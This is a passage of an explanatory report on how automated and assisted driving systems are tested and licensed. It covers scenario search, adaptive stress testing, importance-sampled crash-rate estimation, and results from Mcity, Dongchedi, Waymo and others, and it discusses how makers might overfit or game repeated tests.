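Most combinations of distance and speed are easy, so a tester who picks them at random learns little from most runs. Researchers use four main methods to focus on the hard ones: writing a fixed list, searching for the worst parameters, stress testing for the most likely crash, and training the surrounding cars to create difficult situations.

The Driver Licensing Test uses a fixed list of situations. Whoever writes such a list tries to cover the situations that matter, usually starting from crash records or the skills a driver needs. Michigan Engineering's *Automated shuttle planned for Detroit starts safety testing at Mcity* (2023) reports that Mcity was using its two-part test on a May Mobility shuttle by 2023. Liu and McGuire later wrote in The Hill of roughly 50 tests and hundreds of scenarios.

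In a parameter search, an algorithm chooses the values. It runs a case in simulation, scores how close the vehicle came to crashing, then changes the values and keeps the changes that brought the vehicle closer to a crash. Zhong and colleagues reviewed 32 papers on testing in realistic simulators and found that some algorithms stopped at the first failure, some searched for the most severe crash, and others collected as many different failures as possible.

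Later work tries to find a wider variety of hard cases. In *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for cases that lower the vehicle's score while directing the search towards untested parts of the range. They also point out that the hard cases change as the system changes, so a collection that defeated last year's software may be easy for this year's. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) tested Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, on scenarios from reconstructed Chinese crashes. The search covered 84 per cent of the safety-critical scenarios, substantially more than a genetic algorithm or random testing did.

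In *SafePlanner*, one of the newest searches, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the code of Apollo's planning software rather than treating it as a black box. They extracted 80 possible transitions between driving situations, such as from following a lane to turning at a junction. They combined these with 32 kinds of behaviour by other vehicles and used an algorithm to mutate that behaviour to make failures more likely. The 20,635 test cases produced 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 root causes. They patched four of the 15, and those problems disappeared. The method is very useful to a developer, but an outside examiner could use it only if the maker shared its code.

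The algorithm was constantly searching for situations that would cause trouble, so the 2.5 per cent figure (520 out of 20,635) reflects how good the search was as much as how bad the driving was, and should not be called a failure rate.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the failure that is most likely to happen. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) presented it for aircraft collision avoidance and cars, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. A learning algorithm controls the pedestrian's movements and the random errors in the car's sensors. It loses a few points whenever the pedestrian or the sensors do something improbable, and at least 10,000 points if the run ends without a collision. The algorithm therefore loses the fewest points by causing a collision through the most probable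 sequence of events.

Koren and colleagues tested a simple driving model that ignored anyone who was not yet in the road, and the algorithm found ways to exploit that. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tended to find crashes that no driver could have avoided and to find the same kinds of crash repeatedly. They reduced both problems by building knowledge about driving into the points system. Lee also described a version that finds failures in one system that do not occur in another, which would be useful for comparing old and new software.

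The fourth approach is to train the surrounding cars to cause trouble, and several recent methods let the tester adjust how much. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) tests vehicles at a junction without signals, in a motorway lane change and at a merge. In *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search*, the tester sets the difficulty as a number, such as 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that mixes real and virtual cars and makes them more aggressive when the tested vehicle copes well. This helps find a system's limits, but it suits a common exam badly because better vehicles face harder tests.

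Trained cars may also attack in ways that no human driver would, and crashes caused that way are weak evidence about the car being tested. Researchers have therefore started to guide the trained cars with records of real crashes. In 1,000 simulated runs on a one-way road, the method in *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) raised collision rates from 1.7–4.5 per cent to 7.9–20 per cent. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) names three biases in simulated danger: in how road users behave, how vehicles move, and how often each kind of crash appears. To correct them, its method looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and steers the simulated traffic towards those. The paper also lists another new approach, in which researchers have a large language model write the collision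 paths.

| Method | What the tester optimises | Result | Crash rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Coverage of known situations | Passes and failures | No |
| Parameter search | Severity, number or variety of failures | A list of failures | No |
| Adaptive stress testing | Likelihood of the path to a crash | The likeliest failures | No |
| Trained background cars | Pressure on the tested vehicle | A list of failures | Only with reweighting |
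| Importance sampling | Precision of the estimate | A rate, with a margin of error | Yes |

### From failures to a crash rate

A regulator cannot tell from a list of failures alone how often the vehicle would crash. Twenty failures in a thousand hard cases may be tolerable if those situations almost never arise, but alarming if one of them arises every day. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. It singles out the third as important for certification. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that methods for finding individual failures tend to settle on a single one, while estimating the probability takes the whole range of failures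 into account.

The obvious way to estimate it is to drive a very long way in ordinary traffic and count the crashes. Importance sampling is a shortcut. The tester makes dangerous situations far more common than they are in real life, then counts each crash for less, in exact proportion. The formula is:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of test miles, and xᵢ is everything the other road users do in mile i. The crash indicator I(xᵢ) is 1 if the system crashes in that mile and 0 otherwise. The probability of meeting that traffic is p(xᵢ) in a mile of real driving and q(xᵢ) in a mile of the test. The fraction p/q is the weight of the mile. The sign Σ means adding up the results for all n miles.

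The method gives the right answer on average because the weights cancel the oversampling. A situation that appears a thousand times more often in the test than in real traffic has a weight of one thousandth, so its total contribution stays the same. This requires only that the test sometimes include every situation in which the system could crash. If q is zero for a situation, its crashes are never counted.

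### A worked example

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in 1 of every 10,000 miles, and the system crashes in 3 per cent of these cut-ins and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is 0.0001 × 0.03, or 3 crashes per million miles. An examiner who does not know this rate wants to estimate it to within 30 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

When crashes are rare, the precision of an estimated crash rate depends almost entirely on how many crashes the examiner sees. Estimating the rate to within 30% at 95% confidence takes about 43 crashes, by the standard calculation (1.96/0.3)². At 3 crashes per million miles, the examiner would have to watch about 14.2 million miles of ordinary driving to see that many.

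If the examiner puts a dangerous cut-in into half of all test miles and the system crashes in 3 per cent of those, it crashes in 1.5 per cent of all test miles. Each crash then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002.

| | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated test |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with a dangerous cut-in | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Crashes per million miles driven | 3 | 15,000 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
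| Miles needed | About 14.2 million | About 2,800 |
| Crashes expected in that distance | 43 | 42 |

After 2,800 miles and 42 crashes, the estimate is 42 × 0.0002 / 2,800, which is again 3 crashes per million miles. The test is about 5,000 times shorter, with the same margin of error.

The examiner could halve the distance again by putting a cut-in into every mile, but that would work only because this system never crashes elsewhere, which the examiner cannot know in advance. If the system also crashed once in every million miles of ordinary driving, its true rate would be about 4 per million. The 2,800-mile test includes 1,400 ordinary miles, so it would have only about a 1 in 700 chance of catching such a crash. If 700 examiners each ran the test, about 699 of them would miss it and report about 3 per million. The one who saw it would have to give it a weight of nearly 2, and would report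 more than 700 per million. The estimates would still be right on average, but an examiner who runs the test only once cannot rely on that. Importance sampling speeds up the measurement of dangers that the tester has thought to make more common, but does almost nothing for the rest.

The result also depends on the natural frequency of dangerous cut-ins, which the accelerated test does not measure. The test measures only the share of cut-ins that end in a crash, which is 3 per cent. The examiner multiplies this by a frequency taken from traffic records, 1 mile in 10,000, so any error in that frequency causes a proportional error in the crash rate. If dangerous cut-ins really occur in 1 mile in 5,000, the true crash rate is 6 per million miles. The examiner would still use a weight of 0.0002 and report 3 per million, with a margin from 2.1 to 3.9 that does not include the true rate. Driving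 more test miles would narrow the margin without correcting the error.

Measuring the frequency of a 1-in-10,000 event to within 10 per cent would also take a lot of driving, about 3.8 million miles of recorded traffic. But ordinary cars with human drivers can do the recording, and the same records can be used for every system and software version as long as traffic stays much the same. That makes the recording worth the effort for a licence with regular retests.

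### From one cut-in to a whole drive

A single cut-in has two variables, but on a real drive dozens of vehicles make new decisions every second. Importance sampling loses efficiency exponentially as the number of altered variables grows. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2021) avoids this problem by altering very few variables. Most crashes involve only one or two vehicles for a short time, so a simulator can leave nearly all the traffic unaltered.

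The test uses a model of motorway traffic built from recorded driving. Every second, each car in the model chooses one of 33 actions: a lane change to either side or one of 31 rates of acceleration. For every action open to every nearby car, the simulator multiplies the probability that a human driver would do it by the probability that it would lead to a crash with the tested vehicle. The product is the action's "criticality", which is zero if a human driver would never do it or if it could not lead to a crash.

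If any car has a criticality above zero, the simulator picks the car with the highest total criticality and makes its dangerous actions more likely. The other cars drive normally. The weight of the run is the product of p/q over all its decisions, which stays manageable because p/q is exactly 1 for every decision the simulator did not alter. The simulator altered fewer than 2 per cent of the decisions made near the tested vehicle.

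To calculate the chance of a crash, the simulator needs a model of how the tested vehicle will react. An outside examiner does not have one, so Feng and colleagues used standard models of human driving as a stand-in. The chosen car sometimes behaves naturally even at critical moments, so that the test can still catch failures the stand-in would not predict. A poor stand-in slows the test without biasing the result, but a poor model of the traffic changes p and so makes the result wrong.

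Testing one of the two systems to a margin of error of 30 per cent took about 87,000 simulated 400-metre stretches in altered traffic, compared with 44 million in unaltered traffic. For the other, safer system, the numbers were about 23,000 and 141 million. The safer system crashed in 4.6 per cent of the altered stretches, although in normal traffic it would have gone about 1.5 million miles between crashes. After weighting, the rate for each type of crash matched the rate in unaltered traffic, within the margin of error.

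### Mcity's Driving Intelligence Test

The second part of Mcity's programme, the Driving Intelligence Test, applies this method in a simulated town. The vehicle drives laps of a copy of the Mcity track, which has six junctions with signals, three roundabouts and a 1,000-foot stretch of main road. A lap ends when the vehicle completes it or crashes. The other cars start in different places and behave differently each time.

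In standard traffic models, drivers never crash, so Liu and colleagues had to add human error. At each step, every simulated driver has a small probability of failing to notice something nearby, such as another car or a red light, for a certain time. The researchers adjusted these probabilities until the simulated drivers crashed about as often as real ones. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The researchers also compared the types and locations of the crashes with real ones, because the total could be right even with too many rear-end crashes and too few at junctions. Part I of the 2026 revision describes making the adjustment in rounds. In each round, the researchers may at most halve or double the probability of any one kind of error, then they run the traffic again and compare it with the records.

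The simulator then multiplies the probability of each potential collision by 3,000, up to a ceiling of 1 in 10 at junctions and 1 in 100 elsewhere. A dangerous move with a natural probability of 1 in 100,000 rises to 3 in 100 at a junction and 1 in 100 in a roundabout. The ceilings keep one type of crash from crowding out the others.

Matching the crash records makes the assumed frequencies more credible, but those records describe people driving among people. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, an earlier paper from the Michigan group, acknowledges that drivers may behave differently around an automated car. If they cut in more often because they expect it to give way, the frequency taken from human traffic is too low, and so is the estimated crash rate. Ge and colleagues object more generally that a method that weighs frequency and danger together has difficulty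 eliminating its estimation errors. Their alternative avoids this problem by ignoring frequency, but its score is not a crash rate.

The Driving Intelligence Test produces a crash rate per mile, a breakdown by type of crash, and four grades of severity based on the difference in speed at impact, from under 5 mph to over 15 mph. It has no pass mark, so a regulator would still have to decide what crash rate is acceptable. The crash rate excludes laps in which the simulation or the driving system behaves abnormally, for instance when the vehicle gets stuck. Kim and colleagues count immobility itself as a failure, which seems the better rule for a licence, since a car that suddenly stops in a roundabout endangers the people behind it.

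## How have systems done when tested?

Liu and colleagues (2025) put a complete driving system through both parts of Mcity's programme. They chose Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source Autoware, because researchers can easily obtain it. It is a Level 4 system, meant to drive without supervision. They acknowledge that it may not match a commercial system such as Waymo's.

### Autoware takes the licensing test

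In simulation, Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios in the Driver Licensing Test, and therefore failed the test as a whole. It passed 499 of the 723 individual cases, or 69 per cent. One sentence in the paper gives eight scenario passes, but the abstract and the full table of results support six passes and eight failures.

The failures make more sense if one pairs the scenarios by who should have given way.

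| Situation | Cases failed when Autoware had to give way | Cases failed when the other party had to |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn at a junction | 0 of 53 | 21 of 57 |
| Right turn at a junction | 11 of 37 | 39 of 72 |
| Entering a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 55 of 74 |
| Pedestrian crossing the street | 0 of 50 (at a crosswalk) | 26 of 33 (elsewhere) |

Autoware also failed all 51 cases in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane. It was much better at following traffic rules than at coping with people who broke them. A human examiner might well have missed this weakness, because most of the traffic on an ordinary test drive follows the rules.

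In one failed case, a pedestrian stepped out 14.7 metres ahead, away from any crosswalk. The researchers had graded this scenario as low risk. Autoware did not brake until it was very close, and then slowed by at most 2.5 metres per second every second, so it hit the pedestrian. Perception errors cannot explain the delay, because the researchers had bypassed Autoware's perception software and given it the exact position of every road user.

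In another case, a car turned left across Autoware's path, and Autoware needed to brake at more than 4.3 m/s² to avoid it. Autoware reacted within a second but never braked harder than 3 m/s².

Autoware also passed some scenarios despite reacting slowly. It took an average of 1.31 seconds to react to pedestrians at a crosswalk and 1.02 seconds when joining a roundabout. Three-quarters of human drivers react faster than that. It passed because the test counted only collisions, and it avoided all of them in those scenarios.

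### Three crashes in a thousand miles

In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of the simulated town. After weighting, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles. The researchers compared this with a human rate of 3 per million miles and concluded that Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often as an average driver.

The two rates may not count the same kinds of crash. The human rate comes from Michigan's crash records, which can include only reported crashes. For Autoware, the researchers counted every simulated collision, including those with a speed difference of less than 5 mph, which many human drivers would not report. Such minor collisions can make up a large share of the total. In 43 per cent of the crashes Waymo has reported under federal rules, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than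 1 mph.

The roads may also differ, since Michigan's drivers cover many miles on motorways and country roads, while every lap of Mcity is full of junctions and roundabouts. The simulated human drivers crashed at about the human rate on the same streets, but only because the researchers had tuned them to.

Other choices made Autoware's results look better. It did not have to detect anything for itself, and the researchers left out the laps in which it got stuck.

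Despite these caveats, we can safely conclude that this version of Autoware drove far worse than people do. If nine in ten of its collisions were too minor for anyone to report, it would still have about 300 reportable crashes per million miles, 100 times the human rate. The estimate of 1,000 times the human rate is too uncertain to quote as a measurement.

### Ten cases for a Tesla

The researchers then tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software on the track. Despite its name, the software requires a person to supervise it, so this was a test of driver assistance. They staged five cases in which a car turned left across the Tesla's path and five in which a child-sized dummy crossed the road outside a crosswalk, with at least one case at each risk level. The Tesla drove at 20 mph and passed all ten.

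In simulation, Autoware had failed 47 of the 90 cases in the same two scenarios. The Tesla's result is respectable by comparison, especially since it had to use its own cameras. But it faced only ten cases, and a system that fails one case in ten would still have about a 35 per cent chance of passing ten chosen at random. The test also left out the other 12 scenarios. Liu and his colleagues say they lacked the resources for a full test and only wanted to show that their method works on a commercial car.

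Autoware also drove a Lincoln around the real track among virtual cars, and it crashed much as it had in simulation. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it.

### Dongchedi's staged accidents

In July 2025 Dongchedi, a Chinese car website backed by ByteDance, published a much larger comparison. Its testers staged 15 typical accidents on closed sections of real road, using dummies and mock vehicles. They needed real roads because some makers' systems will not switch on elsewhere. All the systems were Level 2 assistance, as Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025) makes clear, though news reports often called this a self-driving test.

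Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes the six motorway scenarios:

- The car ahead swerves away and reveals a stopped car.
- Roadworks block the lane after a short warning.
- At night, a parked truck juts into the lane beside roadworks.
- At night, an unlit car stands across two lanes.
- A car joins from a slip road and cuts straight across to the left lane.
- A boar runs across the road.

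According to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025), 36 cars passed 44 of 183 motorway runs, or 24 per cent. In nine city scenarios, 26 cars passed 103 of 233 runs, or 44 per cent. No car passed every test, and Bridging News reports that 15 models passed none of the motorway scenarios.

The title of Dongchedi's video refers to 216 crashes, which is 36 cars multiplied by six scenarios. Not every car attempted every scenario. Some were too badly damaged to continue, including a Mercedes that lost its radar sensor when it hit the boar, and Dongchedi entered only the best car of each brand in some of the harder scenarios. Cars failed 139 motorway runs, and some of those failures may not have been crashes.

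Tesla performed best. Its Model 3 and Model X each passed five of the six motorway scenarios, and the Model X was the only car to avoid the boar. In the city, the Model X passed eight of nine scenarios and the Model 3 passed five. Eleven of the 26 cars hit the child dummies that moved into the road, according to Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands*.

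The ranking is much weaker evidence than the overall pass rate. Dongchedi scored only one attempt per scenario, so a car that avoids a given hazard half the time would pass or fail by luck. The two Teslas failed different motorway scenarios, with the Model X driving into roadworks that the Model 3 handled. Aito's M8 passed one of six motorway scenarios, while the cheaper M7 passed two of five. At the roundabout, the Model 3 drove into a cycle lane on its first attempt and took the correct route on its second.

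Critics complained that the speeds and following distances differed between models, and some alleged that people had interfered with the cars or covered their sensors. Dongchedi replied that every car had faced the same conditions, and that the results applied only to these scenarios, not to a system's overall ability. CCTV, the state broadcaster, first presented the test as a joint project but later removed the reference to a partnership from its post.

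The dispute over speeds matters most, because nobody can repeat the test fairly without the exact speeds and gaps. A shorter gap can make an easy case impossible, as the braking formula for the cut-in shows. Electrek reports that Dongchedi's driver often said the cars were following too closely. If a system set that gap itself, the short distance was part of its bad driving, but if the tester set it, the result counts somewhat less against the system.

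### The same car, different marks

A car's rank also depends on what the test measures. D1EV, another Chinese publication, ranks driver-assistance systems by their scores in six rounds of city driving. Tesla was 13th in its November 2025 table, according to Global China EV, four months after winning Dongchedi's test. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that the consultancy P3 put a car with Huawei's system first in its 2026 comparison, with 4.46 points out of 5. These results can all be correct, since a system can be good at emergencies and mediocre in everyday traffic.

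Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, assessed the driver assistance in nine models in 2025. Tesla's Model S avoided every collision in the adaptive cruise control scenarios and received full points for that part. But its overall grade was only "Moderate", and Carscoops reports that it scored 30 per cent for "Assistance Competence".

Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) criticised the Model S for monitoring its driver only through the steering wheel, for disengaging its assistance when the driver steered against it, and for the name "Autopilot", which it called misleading. These criticisms are sensible for assisted driving, but they would hardly apply to a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, so a licence for automated systems could not simply reuse Euro NCAP's marking scheme.

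### Waymo against an attentive human

Waymo tested its own fully automated driving software in simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with the software, one at a time. When the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had led to the crash, it avoided every collision, though most careful drivers would not have made that move either. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it prevented 82 per cent of the collisions and made another 10 per cent less severe.

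The second result can be judged against what a good human driver would have done. Waymo built a model of such a driver, called NIEON, who is unimpaired and always watching the conflict. This is a stricter standard than the average motorist, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. Waymo (2022) reported that its software prevented 75 per cent of the crashes in which it entered a conflict, compared with 62.5 per cent for NIEON, and removed 93 per cent of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84 per cent for NIEON.

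There were only 16 such conflicts, so the software prevented 12 crashes and the model 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The software also had a lower risk of serious injury than the model in all 16, which is somewhat stronger evidence. Waymo said it aimed to try out a method, not to set an exact specification.

Waymo has since used the NIEON benchmark more widely. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues describe a test programme in which another road user starts a conflict and Waymo's system must take urgent evasive action. Waymo (2022) reported that its system matched or outperformed NIEON, both on collisions overall and on those that could cause serious injury. The company also compares the results with those of earlier software versions, so the programme also serves as a regression test.

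NIEON mainly models when a person would react. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a successor that also models whether the person would brake, swerve or do both. The new model, developed with TU Delft and published in *Nature Communications*, needs no human annotation, so a tester could apply it to thousands of scenarios. Waymo released the research code under a non-commercial licence. Outsiders can examine the benchmark but cannot repeat Waymo's results, because the driving software remains private.

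### Examiners in the real world

In 2024, Hyundai put a robotaxi it had developed with Motional through a simulated version of an ordinary driving exam in Las Vegas. InsideEVs' *Hyundai Ioniq 5 Robotaxi Passes Simulated Driving Test In Las Vegas* reports that it made no mistakes. The test was a publicity exercise on a closed course, and the exam was designed for people, with all the assumptions that London and Danks describe.

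An independent trial in Berlin on 11 June 2026 came closer to a real exam. EDGAR, a research vehicle from the Technical University of Munich, drove itself three times along a city route while three teams of inspectors from Germany's technical inspection association scored it. *Germany just gave self-driving cars their first real exam* (Tarantas News, 2026) describes this as a trial of the scoring method more than of the car. Using three teams was a good choice, because a licence would mean little if the result depended on which team did the scoring.

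The newest official results in the United States are for driver assistance. In May 2026, a later-release version of the 2026 Tesla Model Y became the first vehicle to pass NHTSA's new pass/fail tests, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*. The four tests cover basic features: automatic braking for pedestrians, lane keeping, blind-spot warning and blind-spot intervention (Electrek, *Tesla Model Y first to pass NHTSA’s new ADAS tests*). NHTSA was investigating Tesla's more ambitious Full Self-Driving system at the same time (The Next Web, 2026), so the pass did not settle the agency's doubts about that system.

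Two evaluations of Full Self-Driving used longer drives. AMCI Testing, an American firm that compares vehicles, drove more than 1,000 miles with the system and found clear progress but persistent faults in route planning, according to CCJ's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger*. Tesla drove fixed routes in six European cities and separated the results by weather and time of day. This was worth doing because Tesla's fleet-wide figures do not control for traffic, weather or road difficulty, and drivers choose when to switch the system on, as Tesla acknowledges in *Article 39*.

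The main tests differ a great deal in how far an outsider could check them.

| Test | Product | Who ran it | Repeated runs | Could others reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mcity, simulation | Autoware, full automation | University researchers | Three per case, then about 3,500 laps | Yes, the code and data are public |
| Mcity, track | Tesla Model 3, assistance | University researchers | Not stated | Only with the same software version |
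| Dongchedi | 36 cars, assistance | Car website | One scored attempt | Roughly, since critics dispute the speeds and gaps |
| Waymo against NIEON | Waymo's system, full automation | The maker | Not stated | No, the driving software is private |
| Berlin | EDGAR, automated research vehicle | Independent inspectors | Three drives | Roughly, since traffic varies |

The most reproducible results are for a system that carries no paying passengers in the study, while outsiders have to trust Waymo for the results on its robotaxis. A common test run by an outside examiner would be most useful for making results like Waymo's easier to verify.

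### Faults that ordinary driving had hidden

Dongchedi's drivers let dangerous situations continue, which showed what the systems did when nobody intervened. A supervising driver normally takes over too early for anyone to learn this. Many of the cars first tried to swerve, even with traffic beside them, then returned to their lane and braked too late. Xiaomi's SU7 began emergency braking, briefly stopped slowing, then braked again before it crashed. In the city, several cars hit something and kept driving until the test driver stopped them.

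ADAC, the German motoring club, tested the automatic emergency braking of six current car models in the dark. The systems had trouble with pedestrians in reflective clothing, according to Autohaus' *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten*.

Mcity's simulated laps exposed three different faults in Autoware. One, already listed in the manual as a known limitation, was that it did not account for other cars' traffic lights when predicting where they would go. As a result, it stopped on green in the middle of a junction for a car that was about to stop at red. Another was that it did not give way when it had the right of way. In a roundabout, it did not respond to an aggressively driven car until that car was already in its path, which caused several crashes.

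The remaining fault, the rare one in the small roundabout, depended on the exact position of another car. That car edged into Autoware's path as it entered. Autoware correctly planned a new route to keep its distance, but the replanning triggered an error that left it stuck. Liu and his colleagues reported the problem to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

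## Can a test be repeatable and still hard to game?

Once Autoware's developers had fixed the roundabout error, an examiner could learn little more about the software by staging the same situation again. Any fixed driving test has a similar problem. Reusing the same scenarios lets an examiner compare this year's software with last year's, but the makers gradually learn how to pass them. Nobody can rehearse new scenarios, but a higher score may mean only that they were easier.

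### Why old scenarios lose their value

Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, argued in Robohub's *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?* (2017) that every car should, in theory, have a clean record in simulation. Developers will fix any error they find there unless they decide it isn't really an error or is too rare to bother with. A new scenario is therefore most valuable until it exposes a problem. After that, every maker using the simulator fixes the fault, and the examiner needs new scenarios.

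Templeton expected new sets of test scenarios to become harder to write. As simulators include more known situations, fewer real ones are left to add, and those may be too odd to be a good measure of how well a car drives. He also expected developers to pay more than a government agency for new and dangerous scenarios, which gives the people who write the best ones a reason to sell them to the developers being tested.

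The argument is stronger about scores than about safety. If every maker fixes how its cars respond to a child stepping out from behind a van, the test has done some good, even though it no longer separates good cars from bad ones. How much good it has done depends on the fix. A developer might teach the car to expect pedestrians behind parked vehicles, or might just adjust a threshold until the car brakes for a dummy at the height and distance used in the test. The narrow adjustment is overfitting, which improves performance on known cases but not on similar new ones. Both cars would pass the old test, so the examiner needs unfamiliar cases to tell them apart.

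Overfitting requires no dishonesty, but a developer can also cheat by writing software that recognises the test. Templeton contrasted driving tests with emissions tests, where it makes sense to repeat the same measurement after a failure. Yet the best-known example of this kind of cheating involved an emissions test. Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that recognised the official laboratory test and ran the full pollution controls only then. Researchers discovered higher emissions when they measured the cars on ordinary roads, and the company later paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion in the United States.

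A self-driving car can pick up more clues that it is being tested than a diesel engine can. Some systems in Dongchedi's comparison would not switch on away from real roads, so their behavior already depends on location. A dummy on a robotic platform also doesn't look or move quite like a child. A dishonest maker could use such clues to make the car behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen did, and an examiner would not discover this by repeating the test on the same track.

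### Keeping the scenarios secret

In a 2019 exchange with Templeton, a commenter signing as FKA proposed that an independent tester should not show makers its simulated scenarios in advance, and should give a maker that failed only the scenario it had failed. FKA thought this might weed out some incompetent cars, but would probably have opposed making the test compulsory.

Templeton replied that the makers would get the scenarios anyway, because their cars record what they encounter. The tester could order them to turn off the recording, but they would have strong motives to disobey, and would see doing so as giving themselves the best chance of passing rather than cheating. FKA answered that a government programme could impose very large penalties, and cited Volkswagen. That answer is reasonable for a compulsory test, but a voluntary tester could not impose such penalties and would have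 to rely on contracts and reputation.

Even a large pool of scenarios does not stay secret for long if the cars keep recording. Suppose the tester has 10,000 scenarios and each sitting uses a random 723, the number of cases in Mcity's licensing test. A maker would have seen 7 per cent of the pool after one sitting and just over half after ten. Ten makers that shared their recordings would have seen the same share after one sitting each.

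Templeton's other objection concerns safety more than fairness. If a government laboratory knows of a situation that cars can't handle and keeps it secret, someone may be hurt when a car encounters it on the road. This seems right. The laboratory could publish every scenario after its first use, but it would then have to keep writing replacements.

### Publishing the range and drawing the numbers

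An examiner can announce the kind of situation and withhold only the exact numbers. She might publish that a car will cut in at a gap of 5 to 40 metres, and how likely each gap is, then draw the actual gaps at random on test day. A maker that prepares its car for every gap in the range has more or less taught it to handle cut-ins, which is what the examiner wanted.

Mcity's Driving Intelligence Test applies the same idea to a whole town. The traffic changes on every lap, which Liu and colleagues say reduces the risk of gaming. The test's rules are still repeatable, because the simulator draws the traffic for every system from one distribution. An examiner can therefore compare two systems' crash rates within a margin of error, even though they never meet exactly the same traffic.

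A maker can still learn the distribution that the test draws from. Mcity's simulated drivers follow two standard models, one for keeping their distance and one for changing lanes, with random lapses of attention. A system trained among them for long enough might rely on habits that real drivers don't have. The streets also stay the same, so a maker could tune its software for the three roundabouts, much as a learner memorises the local test route. Changing the map might reveal such tuning, which running more laps would not.

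Drawing test cases at random also adds luck to the ranking. Suppose one system fails 5 per cent of all possible cases and another fails 8 per cent. If the examiner draws 100 cases for each, the worse system will do at least as well as the better one nearly a quarter of the time. With 1,000 cases each, this would happen less than 1 per cent of the time.

### A new paper at every sitting

The examiner could instead write new scenarios for each sitting and give every candidate the same ones. This removes some of the luck, since no candidate gets an easier draw, and nobody can rehearse. It is also expensive and makes it difficult to compare years. If the average score rises from 80 to 90 per cent, the cars may have improved, or the test may have become easier.

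One way to check whether a new test is harder than earlier ones is to run the same version of an open-source system, such as Autoware, through each test. If its score falls, the new test is probably harder. This is only a rough check, because a test that happens to include more roundabouts would be harder for Autoware than for a system that handles them well.

One compromise is to combine fixed and changing scenarios. DGITM (2025), a document from a directorate of the French transport ministry, describes a core of about ten "essential" scenarios, most with set values, that every system would have to face whatever its use. Testers would also generate scenarios, drawing partly on experience from the road, to cover as many foreseeable situations as possible. The fixed core would allow comparisons, but makers would soon learn to pass it, so after a few years it would serve mainly as a minimum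 standard. The generated scenarios would have to provide the harder part of the exam.

### Tests aimed at one system

All these remedies assume that different systems should face the same test, or at least tests drawn by the same rules. In *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (2022), Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, reject the usual practice of using one set of cases for every vehicle. They study deliberate tampering with what a car sees, and argue that an evaluation of this danger has to try to defeat the specific protection being tested. A weakness that would rarely matter by chance becomes serious once an attacker finds it and can use it repeatedly.

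One experiment used stop signs printed with patterns that make image-recognition software miss them. The attacker could also raise, tilt or turn the sign slightly. The experiment tested two protections. The first compared two image detectors with each other and with a map of where the stop signs should be, and alerted the driver to suspicious disagreements. The second was a sham that never raised an alarm. The two received similar scores on some of the altered signs, so a fixed test made up of those signs would have rated the sham about as highly as the working protection.

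The researchers then had an algorithm search for a sign that would defeat the working protection. All 150 attempts failed. Each simulation took about an hour, and the two experiments together took more than ten days.

An examiner could also make a test common to every system by standardising the search for failures instead of the test cases. Every system would face the same algorithm for up to the same number of attempts, and its score would be the number of attempts before it failed. But the score would depend on the algorithm as well as the system, since a system that withstands 150 attempts by one algorithm might fail on the tenth attempt by a better one.

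Researchers keep developing better opponents for the tested car. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that uses a large language model to identify which road user in a harmless scene could threaten the car. The platform then adds other vehicles on risky paths to make a collision more likely. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* also calls for opponents that adapt to the tested car as it drives, but proposes standard measures for both the examiner and the car. Standard measures make results easier to read, but scores from different years still aren't comparable if the opponent has changed.

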